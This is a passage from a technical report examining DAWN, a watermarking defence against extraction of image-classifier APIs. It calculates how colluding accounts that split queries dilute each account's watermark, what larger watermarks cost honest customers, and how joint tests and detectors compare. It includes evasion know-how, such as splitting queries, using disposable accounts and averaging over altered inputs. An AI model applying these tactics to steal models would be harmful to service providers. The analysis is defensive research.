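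Fingerprinting identifies copies by features that the provider's model already has, so it requires no wrong answers. Many fingerprinting methods compare how two models respond to a set of test pictures. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an accuser can make unrelated models look alike by choosing pictures so easy that every model answers them correctly and with high confidence. In the method it proposes, the provider adjusts the test pictures until its model's outputs spell out a signature fixed in advance, and the judge looks for that signature in the suspect model's outputs. The paper reports that this stopped every false claim in its tests and produced no false alarms on independent models. The fingerprint can help to prove copying, but it can't replace DAWN's account-specific watermarks, because it is the same whichever customer's queries the attacker used and so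 can't identify the account.

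## What splitting the queries does to each account's watermark

If k accounts share an attack of N queries equally, the API marks about r_w × N of the answers, just as it would for a single account. Each account then holds only about

r_w × N / k

triggers. Because the API marks a picture without regard to who sends it, the surrogate still learns the whole watermark, but the provider has registered that watermark in k separate pieces.

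Some other defences ignore the sender too. *FlowGuard* (2026), which protects intrusion detectors in energy systems, judges each query by how well it fits a statistical model of normal inputs. Spreading the queries over a hundred identities doesn't help an attacker, because the filter makes the same decision on each query whoever sends it. Splitting does weaken DAWN, which, unlike a filter, must later connect the triggers to accounts. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) deals with a similar problem. Its monitor estimates how much of a decision tree each user could rebuild from the answers received so far, and warns the provider when the estimate passes a threshold. Colluders could each stay below the threshold, so the monitor also makes the estimate for groups of users with their queries pooled.

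### Dividing 27 triggers

The effect of a split on the probability of a chance match follows from Equation 3, though Szyller and colleagues don't work it out. Suppose two accounts share the attack on the object classifier, with 13 of the 27 triggers in one account and 14 in the other. With a tolerated error rate of 0.5, seven matches are enough for either account. For the account with 13 triggers, there are 1,716 ways to choose the six mismatches, and the chance that the other seven triggers all match is (1/256)⁷, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. An unrelated model therefore passes with a probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. For the account with 14 triggers, the probability is about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, because there are twice as many ways to choose the mismatches.

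The required probability was 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶, so the probability for each account is several hundred billion times too high. The table extends the calculation to more accounts. Its last column gives the expected number of chance matches if the judge tested an unrelated model against a million watermarks of that size.

| Accounts | Triggers each | Matches required | Chance of passing by luck | Chance matches in a million tests |
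|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 14 | 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 2 | 13 or 14 | 7 | 2.3 or 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | less than 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 |
| 27 | 1 | 1 | 0.0039 | 3,900 |

The target is so strict that missing it isn't always a practical problem. With two accounts, the chance of a false match among a million watermarks is still less than one in ten million, low enough that most people would accept a match as proof. With three accounts, the chance is about one in 9,000. With nine, however, the judge should expect dozens of innocent accounts to match, so a match couldn't serve as proof under any reasonable standard.

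The judge could also demand more matches from a small watermark. To meet the original target, the accounts with 13 and 14 triggers would each need 12 matches. If the surrogate has learned each trigger with a probability of 93.5%, their watermarks would pass about 79% and 94% of the time, respectively. With three accounts of nine triggers each, even nine matches would miss the target, because the probability of getting all nine by chance is 2.1 × 10⁻²², about 4,000 times too high.

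### Whether a part is as good as the whole

Szyller and colleagues write that each sub-watermark has "the same expectation for success" as the whole watermark. That's true of watermark accuracy. If the attacker distributes the pictures among the accounts at random, a surrogate that repeats 93.5% of all the recorded wrong answers will repeat, on average, 93.5% of each account's.

An account's watermark accuracy tends to stray further from the average when the account has fewer triggers. The standard deviation is about five percentage points with 27 triggers and 14 points with three, when the only possible results are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. A real copy is therefore more likely to fail the 50% test when the judge has only part of the watermark. The effect is small for the object classifier, where an account with three triggers would still pass about 99% of the time and one with a single trigger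 93.5% of the time. It is larger for the small CIFAR-10 network, whose surrogate repeated only 71% of the wrong answers. That surrogate would almost never fail with all 109 triggers, but if 36 accounts shared the attack and held about three triggers each, each would fail about one time in five.

An attacker can make this worse by discarding some of the answers before training. Szyller and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the attacker loses training data, but discarding answers works better against small watermarks. Suppose someone attacking the object classifier discards a random 30% of the answers, so the surrogate repeats only about 65% of the registered wrong answers. The full watermark of 27 triggers would then fail the 50% test about 5% of the time, compared with 28% for a sub-watermark of three.

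The more serious problem is that the evidence can be weak even when an account passes. A single match counts as success just as 14 matches out of 27 do, but an innocent account would produce a single match once in 256 cases and 14 out of 27 practically never. Szyller and colleagues acknowledge in the next paragraph of their paper that the provider must enlarge the watermark in proportion to the number of colluders to keep the same reliability. So their statement about equal expectations can't mean that splitting leaves the evidence equally strong.

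### How many triggers an account happens to collect

Dividing 27 by the number of accounts gives only the average number of triggers per account. Each of an account's n queries independently has probability r_w of collecting a trigger, so the number the account collects follows a binomial distribution. Because r_w is so small, the simpler Poisson distribution is a close approximation. Its standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or 5.2 triggers for a mean of 27 and 3.7 for a mean of 13.5.

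This affects the provider's planning, which Szyller and colleagues base on averages. For 95% of accounts to reach 27 triggers, the mean must be about 36, not 27. If two colluders split an attack that yields 27 triggers on average, each has less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching 27.

When each account's share of the queries is very small, many accounts have no triggers. If 27 accounts share the attack equally, about ten will have no triggers, ten will have one and seven will have two or more. The provider can't link the accounts without triggers to the surrogate by testing their watermarks, no matter how well the surrogate learned the wrong answers.

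Query limits can push an attacker to split queries much more finely than this. *CLUES* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2024) studied thieves who collude to copy image generators, and measured how many images online services would give a free account. One service stopped after 100, and the highest limit reached was 3,333. If a classifier allowed only 100 queries per account, an attack of 100,000 queries would take 1,000 accounts. At the object classifier's watermark rate, only about 27 of them would hold a trigger.

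### Proving ownership and naming the colluders

To prove only that the suspect model is a copy, a provider needs enough evidence against just one account, since under DAWN's rules any one registered watermark that passes is sufficient. To name everyone who took part, the provider needs enough evidence against every account. Splitting the queries affects the provider's ability to name everyone far more than its ability to prove copying.

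The next table shows the difference for the object classifier at its original watermark rate. Szyller and colleagues don't give these probabilities, which are calculated here under three assumptions: the number of triggers varies from account to account, the surrogate has learned each trigger with a probability of 93.5%, and the judge adjusts the number of matches required so that every test meets the target of 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶.

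| Accounts sharing the attack equally | At least one meets the target | All of them meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 90% | 48% |
| 3 | 52% | 1% |
| 4 | 20% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 5 | 7% | less than 1 in a billion |

Random variation in the number of triggers helps the provider verify ownership, because only one account has to reach the target of 11. If each of the three accounts collected exactly nine triggers, none would reach it. But if nine is the mean, each account has about a 29% chance of collecting 11 or more.

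The gap between the two goals remains even if the provider enlarges the watermark until each colluder triggers it 27 times on average. With ten colluders, at least one would almost certainly reach 27 triggers, but the chance that all ten would is about one in 600. Raising the mean to 36 would increase that chance to 59%, and raising it to about 42 would increase it to 95%.

Research on tracing leaked copies usually aims to identify at least one colluder, not necessarily all of them. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the example of film reviewers who each receive a differently marked copy and splice scenes from several copies into a pirated version. Codes designed for this situation guarantee that the distributor can identify one of the colluders, provided there aren't too many. Szyller and colleagues have a more ambitious goal: they expect the judge to have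 a successful test for each colluder.

### When one account sends most of the queries

The calculations so far assume an equal split, which is the attacker's best choice for defeating the proof of ownership. With k accounts, any unequal split gives at least one account more than 1/k of the queries.

If two accounts divide the attack on the object classifier 80 to 20, they average 21.6 and 5.4 triggers. The busier account meets the target about 99% of the time, while under an equal split the chance that at least one account meets it is 90%. With three accounts, the chance of proving ownership rises from 52% under an equal split to about 87% under a 60–20–20 split.

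Colluders may struggle to split the queries equally. In *CLUES*, they differ in computing power and in the number of queries they can make, and a central server assigns each of them work to match. Several firms cooperating on an extraction could well differ in the same ways, while one person with many identical accounts can split the queries as evenly as the limits allow.

However, an uneven split makes it harder for the provider to identify every account. In the 80–20 case, the chance that both accounts meet the target falls from 48% to about 1%. An attacker who cares more about protecting the accounts than about hiding the theft could therefore send most of the queries from a disposable account. If that account sent 81% of the queries and 19 others sent 1% each, about three quarters of the 19 would hold no trigger, compared with a quarter if all 20 had shared the queries equally. The provider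 would probably prove that the model was a copy but identify only the disposable account.

### What colluders learn by comparing answers

Colluders may have another advantage over a single account, because they can compare what they receive. Boneh and Shaw (1998), in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, describe the danger for software, documents and music. If a distributor marks every copy differently, any two customers can compare their copies, find the differences, and alter the marks there to hide their identities. But they can't spot a mark that is the same in all their copies, as *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* (2009) explains.

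DAWN always marks identical pictures the same way, whichever account sends them. Suppose the API instead used a different key for each account, and two accounts sent the same 100,000 pictures to the object classifier. Each would receive about 27 wrong answers, almost all of them to different pictures. The colluders would find about 54 disagreements and could delete those pictures, losing about 0.05% of their data. The expected number of pictures marked for both accounts would be 100,000 × 0.00027², or 0.007, so the deletion would almost certainly remove the whole watermark.

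DAWN gives both accounts the same answer to the same picture, so the same comparison works against the colluders. They pay for each picture twice and find no disagreements, while the provider adds every trigger to both accounts' watermarks. If both accounts send all 100,000 pictures, each holds all 27 triggers, and the judge can test either one as if it had acted alone. This applies only to exact copies, and DAWN has to rely on its mapping function for slightly altered pictures.

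Some defences do the opposite and make the accounts' answers hard to combine. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) protects encoders, which return a list of numbers representing a picture's content instead of a class. It transforms the numbers differently for each account, so a customer can use them normally but an attacker can't directly mix the answers from two accounts. The attacker must first learn to convert one account's numbers into the other's, for instance by sending the same pictures from both and training a network on the pairs. If the attacker converts everything to match a single account, that account has to cover an unusually wide range of pictures, which triggers a separate defence. According to the paper, the least conspicuous way to combine the accounts requires so many conversions that it is impractical for large numbers of accounts. *ADAGE* (2025) applies the same idea to networks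 that analyse graphs and also finds that an accurate conversion is difficult and resource-intensive.

A classifier has less room for a watermark than an encoder, whose output numbers can change without becoming less useful. Changing the class that a classifier returns usually makes the answer wrong, and colluders could find the change by comparing answers.

### Innocent accounts with the same triggers

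Identical answers also mean that any account that sends the same pictures holds the same triggers, even if its owner has no part in the attack. Szyller and colleagues treat each watermark as specific to one account because "Different clients make different queries", but their own Knockoff attacker takes its queries from ImageNet, which many researchers use.

Honest customers do send public collections to commercial APIs. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, queried services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others with standard test sets to see how the services changed over time. For image classification, they sent all 123,287 pictures in a version of COCO, another popular collection, to three services in 2020 and again in 2022. At Google's price of $15 per 10,000 queries, one pass through its service cost about $185. Ramachandran and Atanov (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand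 Vision?*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini and other models on pictures from collections including COCO and ImageNet.

Suppose a researcher sends the COCO pictures to a classifier that marks 0.027% of its answers, and an attacker uses the same pictures to extract it. Each account will collect about 33 triggers, and the surrogate will repeat about 31 of the wrong answers. The researcher's watermark will pass easily, and under the rule that Szyller and colleagues propose, the judge will declare the researcher a perpetrator. Equation 3 doesn't prevent this, because it gives the probability of matching by chance, and the surrogate matches because it learned those wrong answers from the attacker's account.

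A modest overlap isn't dangerous for an account with a large watermark, because an innocent account would generally have to share more than half of its triggers with the attacker to pass the 50% test. Small watermarks are much more vulnerable. If a tenth of an innocent account's pictures are also in the attacker's set and the account has one trigger, the surrogate will match it nearly 10% of the time, rather than once in 256 times. A provider who lowers the standard of proof to catch many small colluders therefore also increases the risk to honest customers who use popular pictures.

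The overlap matters only if both accounts query the same version of the model. DAWN generates a new key for each model, so an account that sent the pictures before an update will have different triggers from one that sent them after it.

Chen and colleagues published the inputs and the answers they had collected. If one of the services had used DAWN, someone else could have trained a surrogate on this data without opening an account. The watermark would then have pointed to the researchers, which would have been correct only in the sense that their queries had produced the training data.

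A judge could reduce these mistakes by using all the triggers to prove ownership but only those unique to one account to name a colluder. An account that only repeated a public test set would then be safe if another account had sent the same pictures. But this would also give colluders a reason to duplicate their queries. If they sent every picture from two accounts, they would pay twice as much, but neither account would have any unique triggers.

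## Larger watermarks: how many colluders can be tolerated, and at what cost

A provider can compensate for a split attack by answering more queries wrongly. If k accounts take part, each needs a watermark of the minimum size, |T_min|, so the attack as a whole has to collect k × |T_min| triggers. An attack of N queries collects r_w × N triggers on average, so the provider needs a watermark rate of

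r_w = k × |T_min| / N.

Rearranged, this gives the number of colluders that the provider can tolerate at a given rate:

k = r_w × N / |T_min|.

With one account, the first formula gives the rates that Szyller and colleagues chose for their six networks. Their paper prints the fraction upside down, as N / |T|, but the rates are right.

Szyller and colleagues give the example of the object classifier with 35 colluders. Each account needs 27 triggers, so the provider needs 945 in 100,000 queries, a rate of 0.945%. The researchers say this keeps the loss of utility below 1%. Accuracy would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the original model is already wrong about a quarter of the time, and replacing a wrong answer with a deliberate error doesn't reduce accuracy. A provider willing to lose a full percentage point of accuracy could mark 1.34% of answers and tolerate 49 colluders.

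The figure of 35 is a calculation, since Szyller and colleagues never ran an attack from several accounts. The calculation is fairly sound. Some accounts will collect fewer than 27 triggers, but if the judge adjusts the pass mark to the number each account holds and the surrogate repeats 93.5% of the wrong answers, all 35 accounts would meet the target about 97% of the time.

### How many colluders each model can tolerate

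The object classifier is the most favourable of the six models. The table shows the rule applied to all six, using Szyller and colleagues' query and trigger counts. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Model copied | Classes | Queries in the attack | Triggers needed per account | Colluders tolerated at a 1% rate | Rate needed for 35 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 25,600 | 109 | 2 | 14.9% |
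| Traffic signs, small network | 43 | 25,520 | 47 | 5 | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 10 | 160,000 | 109 | 14 | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs, large network | 43 | 100,000 | 47 | 21 | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 10 | 100,000 | 109 | 9 | 3.8% |
| Objects | 256 | 100,000 | 27 | 37 | 0.945% |

A model with more classes needs fewer triggers per account, because each match is less likely to happen by chance. The attacks on the three large networks all use 100,000 queries, and the number of tolerated colluders is 37 for the model with 256 classes, 21 for the one with 43 classes, and 9 for the one with 10 classes.

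The number of queries matters just as much. Both traffic-sign networks need 47 triggers per account, but the attack on the large one uses about four times as many queries, so the provider can tolerate about four times as many colluders. The watermark therefore gives the least protection to the models that are easiest to steal. Szyller and colleagues expect "a few tens" of colluders, which the provider can tolerate at a 1% rate for at most two of the six models.

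### Reducing the number of triggers each account needs

The provider can also raise k without giving more wrong answers, by accepting a smaller watermark from each account. One way is to tolerate fewer mismatches. With the minimum sizes that follow from Equation 3, the large networks could tolerate these numbers of colluders at a 1% rate:

| Tolerated error rate | Objects (256 classes) | Traffic signs (43) | CIFAR-10 (10) |
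|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62 | 38 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

An error rate of 0.3 would suit the copies of the object classifier and the large CIFAR-10 network, which repeated over 90% of the wrong answers. But Szyller and colleagues recommend raising the rate to 0.8 against an attacker who uses regularisation, which removes most of the allowance for collusion. With ten classes, even a single account would then have too few triggers. A provider therefore can't rely on the same 945 triggers to withstand both regularisation and 35 colluders.

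The provider can also accept weaker evidence. If it accepts a one-in-a-million chance of any false match among a million accounts, the object classifier needs 13 triggers per account, and the provider can tolerate 76 colluders at a 1% rate. This would still be very strong evidence in a civil dispute, as long as unrelated models match as rarely as Equation 3 assumes.

The provider needs even fewer triggers if it only wants to prove that the suspect model is a copy, because one account with enough triggers is then sufficient. If 35 accounts share the attack and average about 7.3 triggers each, the probability that at least one of them meets the original target is 95%. That takes about 256 triggers in total, or a rate of 0.26%. Naming all 35 colluders therefore requires giving honest customers nearly four times as many wrong answers as proving the theft.

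Identifying one colluder sometimes takes a larger watermark. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers a provider that gives customers differently marked copies of a language model and wants to catch those who pool them. Its design needed an average of about 500 secret test prompts in each copy to detect at least one of three colluding copies almost every time. More are needed because these colluders can compare their copies' answers and suppress the ones that differ, which accounts on a DAWN-protected API can't do.

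### What honest customers pay

Honest customers also get wrong answers at the higher rate, so *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) says r_w should be as small as possible while still allowing reliable detection. Jia and colleagues see a similar conflict in earlier defenses against extraction, all of which make the model less useful to honest users as they make it harder to copy.

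Suppose the object classifier has a million honest accounts, each of which sends 1,000 pictures. At the original rate of 0.027%, about one customer in four receives a deliberately wrong answer. At 0.945%, the average customer receives more than nine. The API gives honest customers about 9.45 million wrong answers to place 945 among the colluders.

Whether that matters depends partly on how accurate the model was originally. The object classifier already misclassifies 25.4% of pictures, and the higher rate would raise this to 26.1%, which few customers would notice. Tolerating 35 colluders would double the large traffic-sign network's error rate from 1.6% to 3.2%. The digit classifier's error rate would rise from 1.3% to about 16%, which is too high for a paid service.

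Deliberate errors are also harder to handle than ordinary ones. A customer can't correct them by asking again, because the API always gives the same answer to the same picture. A confidence threshold doesn't help much either. Many users accept confident answers automatically and have a person check the rest, but DAWN's shuffle can move the highest probability, unchanged, to a wrong class. A picture that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence may then be returned with 99% confidence in a wrong class and accepted without a check.

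A rate of 1% is probably acceptable where mistakes do little harm and people expect some, such as in suggesting tags for personal photographs or grouping products in a catalogue. It is much harder to justify in malware detection or cancer diagnosis, the examples Chakraborty and colleagues give. If a hospital sent 10,000 scans to a classifier at this rate, the API would deliberately change its answer on about 100 of them. Szyller and colleagues don't base their 1% limit on what customers in any field would accept.

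Diagnosis and malware detection, where wrong answers do the most harm, may also need the most of them, because the answer is often one of only two classes and each account then needs at least 84 triggers. In an attack of 100,000 queries, a 1% trigger rate could tolerate at most 11 colluders, and a copy that missed a single trigger would escape detection.

The provider can't easily mark fewer answers for customers it trusts, because an attacker with one trusted account and one ordinary account could then find most of the triggers by comparing answers. Similarly, marking more answers only for suspected accounts would reveal some triggers to anyone with both a suspected and an unsuspected account.

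### Whether a copy would learn 945 wrong answers

The rule for k assumes that a surrogate learns a large watermark as thoroughly as a small one. Szyller and colleagues used 250 triggers in their training tests and called that number an upper bound, but 35 colluders require about four times as many.

However, those 250 triggers meant that 1.05% of the object dataset's 23,703 training pictures had wrong labels, slightly more than the 0.945% in the collusion example. With ordinary training, the network still repeated at least 93% of the wrong answers. This suggests that the proportion isn't a problem for a network of that size, about 21 million parameters. It doesn't show whether the same network can memorise nearly four times as many separate exceptions, although the network would also see four times as many correctly labelled pictures.

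One of the actual extraction attacks seems to have involved a much larger watermark than the paper indicates. Szyller and colleagues calculated that the small CIFAR-10 network needed 109 triggers. But the percentages they report for its surrogate, including those after pruning and with added noise, all fit a watermark of 621 triggers and no smaller one. If the watermark had 621 triggers, the surrogate learned about 442 of the wrong answers, or 71%. That was the lowest share among the six surrogates, though still far above chance. The watermark's size may explain the low share, but the surrogate was also a small network trained mostly on synthetic pictures, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

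Later studies have tested larger sets mainly in the other kind of watermarking, where the provider trains the triggers into its own model. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (2022) increased the number of triggers from 50 to 1,000 in steps of 50, which hardly changed how well the network reproduced the planted labels. The watermark's size was limited by the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, which was greater for handwritten digits and for a set of 101 object classes than for the other datasets. *ROSE* (2022) used 40 to 128 triggers and found no sign that larger sets are harder to learn. On handwritten digits, the network recovered 82.5% of the planted labels with 40 triggers and 87.5% with 128, while the loss of accuracy grew from 0.05 to 0.24 percentage points.

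These results make it more plausible that a network can hold 945 triggers. They are weaker evidence that a thief's copy would hold them, because a provider training its own model can choose suitable triggers and continue training until the model has learned them. In DAWN, the thief controls the training and may stop early or use regularisation. However, the loss of accuracy would occur in the thief's copy, so it wouldn't limit the provider in the same way.

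*Neural Honeytrace* includes an independent test of DAWN against extraction. After an ordinary Knockoff attack, copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier gave the recorded wrong answer on 49% of triggers, well below the 100% that Szyller and colleagues had reported for their large CIFAR-10 network. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because under the test's assumptions attackers send only half of all queries. About half of the recorded triggers therefore presumably came from honest customers, and a copy can't learn a wrong answer that the attacker never received. If so, copies learned nearly all of the triggers the attackers did receive.

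The same test found a more serious weakness when the attacker averaged the answers to several altered versions of each picture. The figure dropped to 6.45%, while the copy's accuracy stayed at 85%. For a classifier of 200 bird species, the worst result was 0.24%, and *Neural Honeytrace* estimates that proving ownership would then take 6.7 million test queries. No tolerable increase in the watermark rate could offset that. The paper's summary of DAWN doesn't mention the mapping function, which Szyller and colleagues designed to stop this kind of attack, so the results may apply only to a version without it.

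The table shows how poor learning affects the claim about 35 colluders. Its results are calculated for the object classifier at a rate of 0.945%, with the attack shared equally and pass marks adjusted to each account's number of triggers. The lowest row uses a training test in which dropout reduced watermark accuracy to 36%. That test used a different network, trained on the same objects, which classified only 59% of pictures correctly.

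| Share of wrong answers the copy repeats | Chance that a given account meets the target | Chance that all 35 meet it | Colluders identified on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.5% | 99.9% | 97% | 35 |
| 71% | 94% | 10% | 33 |
| 36% | 9% | practically none | 3 |

Moderately poor learning would let two or three colluders escape, which the provider could tolerate. Under dropout most of them would escape, but the chance that at least one account met the target would still be about 97%. The larger watermark is therefore much more reliable for proving copying than for identifying everyone involved.

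### When the attacker needs fewer queries

The provider chooses r_w and can calculate |T_min|, but it has to guess N. Szyller and colleagues say a provider can estimate the minimum number of queries needed to train a usable copy. The numbers they use come from published attacks, whose designers had no particular reason to stop at the minimum.

If the provider overestimates how many queries the attackers need, k falls in direct proportion. For example, a provider might set the rate for the object classifier at 0.945% to tolerate 35 colluders, expecting the attackers to make 100,000 queries. If they need only 50,000, they collect about 472 triggers, enough for 17 accounts. If they need only 10,000, they collect 94 or 95, enough for three. Split among 35 accounts, those 10,000 queries would yield an average of 2.7 triggers each, and the provider would be hardly better off than if it had ignored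 collusion.

There are signs that 100,000 is too high. When Szyller and colleagues extracted a second surrogate from the first, accuracy stopped improving before the attack had used all its queries. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, 2019), which introduced the attack on the large networks, reports that a program that learns which pictures to send can make better use of queries in some settings. It also describes making a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API for as little as 30 dollars.

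Attackers have become more efficient since then. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, copied a 95.9%-accurate CIFAR-10 network. With 50,000 pictures of the same kind as the network's training data, their copy reached 95.6% accuracy, against 91.3% for Knockoff. Part of the gain came from training the copy on small, randomly cropped pictures before full-sized ones, which requires no extra queries. For a provider with ten classes and a 1% rate, an attack of 50,000 queries reduces the number of tolerated colluders from nine to four.

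Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker without suitable pictures. Their method compares the names of the target's classes with those of ImageNet's categories and takes more pictures from the categories with similar meanings. With 100,000 pictures chosen this way, the copy was 94.0% accurate. Szyller and colleagues used the same number of ImageNet pictures to copy their large CIFAR-10 network, and their copy was 88.4% accurate. The two experiments used different networks, but an attacker who needs only 88% accuracy could presumably now send far fewer queries.

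*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that the number of queries needed to extract a model depends mostly on whether the attacker has pictures like those the model was trained on, and much less on how cleverly the attacker chooses among them. In its CIFAR-10 example, an attacker with 3,000 such pictures can extract a model by sending only those. If the provider answered 1% of queries wrongly, the whole attack would collect about 30 triggers, but the watermark needs 109 even for a single account. Reaching 109 would require wrong answers to 3.6% of queries. For 35 colluders, the provider would need 3,815 triggers, which is more than the number of queries in the attack, so no rate would be high enough.

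At the other extreme, an attacker who has no pictures and generates them with a neural network may need 20 million queries. A 1% rate would then yield 200,000 triggers, enough for over 1,800 accounts. But Zhu and colleagues found that a copy made this way was only 31% accurate, so the rule for k works best against the attacker who poses the least threat to the provider.

The provider doesn't know which kind of attacker it will face, and a higher price per query won't necessarily deter the more dangerous kind. Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of extraction with that of paying people to label the CIFAR-10 pictures, which they put at 2,000 to 2,400 dollars. The attacker with 3,000 pictures would save money at any price up to 80 cents per answer, while the one who needs 20 million queries would save money only if each answer cost less than 0.012 cents. They also think the threat from extraction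 is often exaggerated, because an attacker with the right pictures has already done much of the work of building a model and mainly saves the cost of labelling. That saving is small for CIFAR-10, because almost anyone can label its pictures. It would be larger for medical scans, which only specialists can label and for which a provider has the least room to raise the watermark rate.

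## Linking accounts and testing their watermarks together

A provider that knows which accounts worked together can join their sub-watermarks and test them as one, so it doesn't need a larger watermark and honest customers receive no extra wrong answers. If 35 accounts share the attack on the object classifier at the original watermark rate of 0.027%, they hold about 27 triggers between them, fewer than one each on average. These triggers provide almost no evidence when each account is tested separately, but together they are as strong as 27 triggers from a single account, and an unrelated model again passes with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻²⁷.

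In DAWN, the judge tests one registered watermark at a time. Szyller and colleagues don't propose a joint test, but it would require few additions to DAWN. The provider would hand over the watermarks of all the accounts in the group. The judge would then check each watermark against its hash on the public board, count shared triggers only once, and apply Equation 3 to the combined set.

The provider must choose the group without looking at how the suspect model answers the triggers. Suppose a million innocent accounts hold one trigger each. An unrelated model will match about 3,900 of the triggers by chance, and the provider could present any 35 of the matching accounts as a group in which every trigger matches. Equation 3 would give this a probability of 2⁻²⁸⁰, but the evidence would be worthless. To rule this out, the provider could publish a hash of its list of linked accounts before anyone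 tests the suspect, as it already does with the watermarks.

### When the provider doesn't know the group

Pooling all the triggers won't help a provider that can't link any accounts, because chance matches from the honest accounts would hide the colluders' matches. If a million honest accounts have each sent 1,000 pictures, they hold about 270,000 triggers, and an unrelated model will match about 1,055 of those, give or take 32. The colluders add only about 25 matches, which is less than this random variation.

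In principle, the judge could instead test every possible group of 35 accounts. A million accounts form about 10¹⁷⁰ such groups, or 2⁵⁶⁵, and any of them could match by coincidence. The judge therefore needs about 565 bits of evidence on top of the 64 required for a single test, or 629 in all. With 256 classes, each matched trigger gives 8 bits, so 79 matches are enough for the whole group, or two to three per account.

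Szyller and colleagues don't make this calculation, which is worked out here under three assumptions. The surrogate repeats every wrong answer, an unrelated model matches each trigger independently with a probability of 1/256, and no two accounts hold the same trigger. For M accounts, k colluders and m classes, the watermark as a whole then needs at least

(64 + log₂ C(M, k)) / log₂ m

triggers. The table compares this with the other two kinds of test for a million accounts and 256 classes. The column for known groups allows for testing up to a million of them.

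| Colluders | Joint test, group known | Joint test, group unknown | Separate test for each account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 13 | 22 |
| 5 | 11 | 20 | 55 |
| 10 | 11 | 31 | 110 |
| 35 | 11 | 79 | 385 |
| 100 | 11 | 192 | 1,100 |

Separate tests need 11 triggers per account here, rather than the 27 that Szyller and colleagues require, because the table assumes every trigger matches, while they allow half to mismatch. Even under the same matching assumption, a joint test for an unknown group of 35 accounts needs only about a fifth as many triggers as separate tests.

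In separate tests, every account needs 84 bits: 20 to allow for a million accounts and 64 to meet the target. A joint test needs fewer because the whole group shares the 64 bits. Allowing for all possible groups takes about 16 bits per member. The provider doesn't need to know the exact number of colluders, because including every group of fewer than 35 accounts adds almost nothing to the 565 bits.

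Real copies don't repeat every wrong answer, so the provider would want a few more triggers. With 100 triggers, the judge could accept up to 14 mismatches, and a surrogate that repeats 93.5% of the wrong answers would pass more than 99% of the time. This requires a watermark rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.945% when 35 colluders are tested separately.

The assumption about unrelated models matters more. If an unrelated model matched a tenth of the triggers instead of one in 256, each match would give only 3.3 bits, and the group would need 190 triggers even with perfect matching.

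### Proving the theft without naming the thieves

The required strength of a match includes 565 bits to allow for the chance that one of the 10¹⁷⁰ possible groups matches by coincidence. The judge still has to find the right group, and can't test that many one by one. Because a group's matches are the sum of its members' matches, the judge can instead send each trigger to the suspect model once and rank the accounts by their matches. However, some of the accounts at the top of the ranking will be innocent.

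Suppose the API marks 0.079% of its answers, enough for 79 triggers in an attack of 100,000 queries. Thirty-five colluders share the attack equally, a million honest accounts send 1,000 pictures each, and the surrogate learns every wrong answer the colluders receive. The judge could then expect to find these accounts with every trigger matched:

| Triggers held by the account | Colluders | Innocent accounts |
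|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 or more | 14 | practically none |

The other four colluders hold no trigger. If the judge picks the 35 accounts with the most matches, the group will contain about 23 colluders and 12 innocent accounts. This group will still pass the joint test, because it has at least as many matches as the true group.

That result would prove ownership, since an unrelated model would practically never match so many triggers in any group of 35. But it wouldn't prove that each member took part, because the judge could replace a colluder who holds no triggers with any other account that holds none without changing the result.

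To accuse an individual account, the provider needs enough evidence from that account's own triggers, as in a separate test. Once the joint test has established that the model is a copy, the standard for each account could reasonably be less strict than 2⁻⁶⁴. If the provider tests a million accounts with five triggers each, the expected number of innocent accounts whose triggers all match the surrogate is about one-millionth. To accuse 35 colluders at that standard, the provider would need 175 triggers, more than twice as many as it needs to prove ownership.

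### Detectors that judge one account at a time

Linking accounts before the test would avoid most of this problem, but many detectors analyze each account separately. PRADA, a detector that shares its name with the attack described earlier, measures how far each new query lies from the same account's earlier ones. It raises an alarm if these distances don't follow the bell curve expected from ordinary use. PRADA can miss an attack even when one account sends every query. In *FDINET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it on four image classifiers and found that it caught at most 28% of Knockoff's queries in batches of 500 and none in batches of 50.

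Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that detectors of this kind fail when an attacker spreads queries over many accounts, and that pooling all traffic helps only partly.

Kesarwani and colleagues built a monitor that can estimate how much a group of users has learned together. In one test, after 1,000 queries from each user, it estimated that a single attacker had extracted 28% of the model, three colluders 51% and five colluders 69%. The test's ten users form only 252 possible groups of five, but a million accounts form about 8 × 10²⁷ groups of five, so the provider would have to narrow down the suspects first. Yao and colleagues found that a monitor of this type gave high estimates for honest customers too, because their varied pictures also reveal a lot about the model.

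### Linking accounts by the pictures they send

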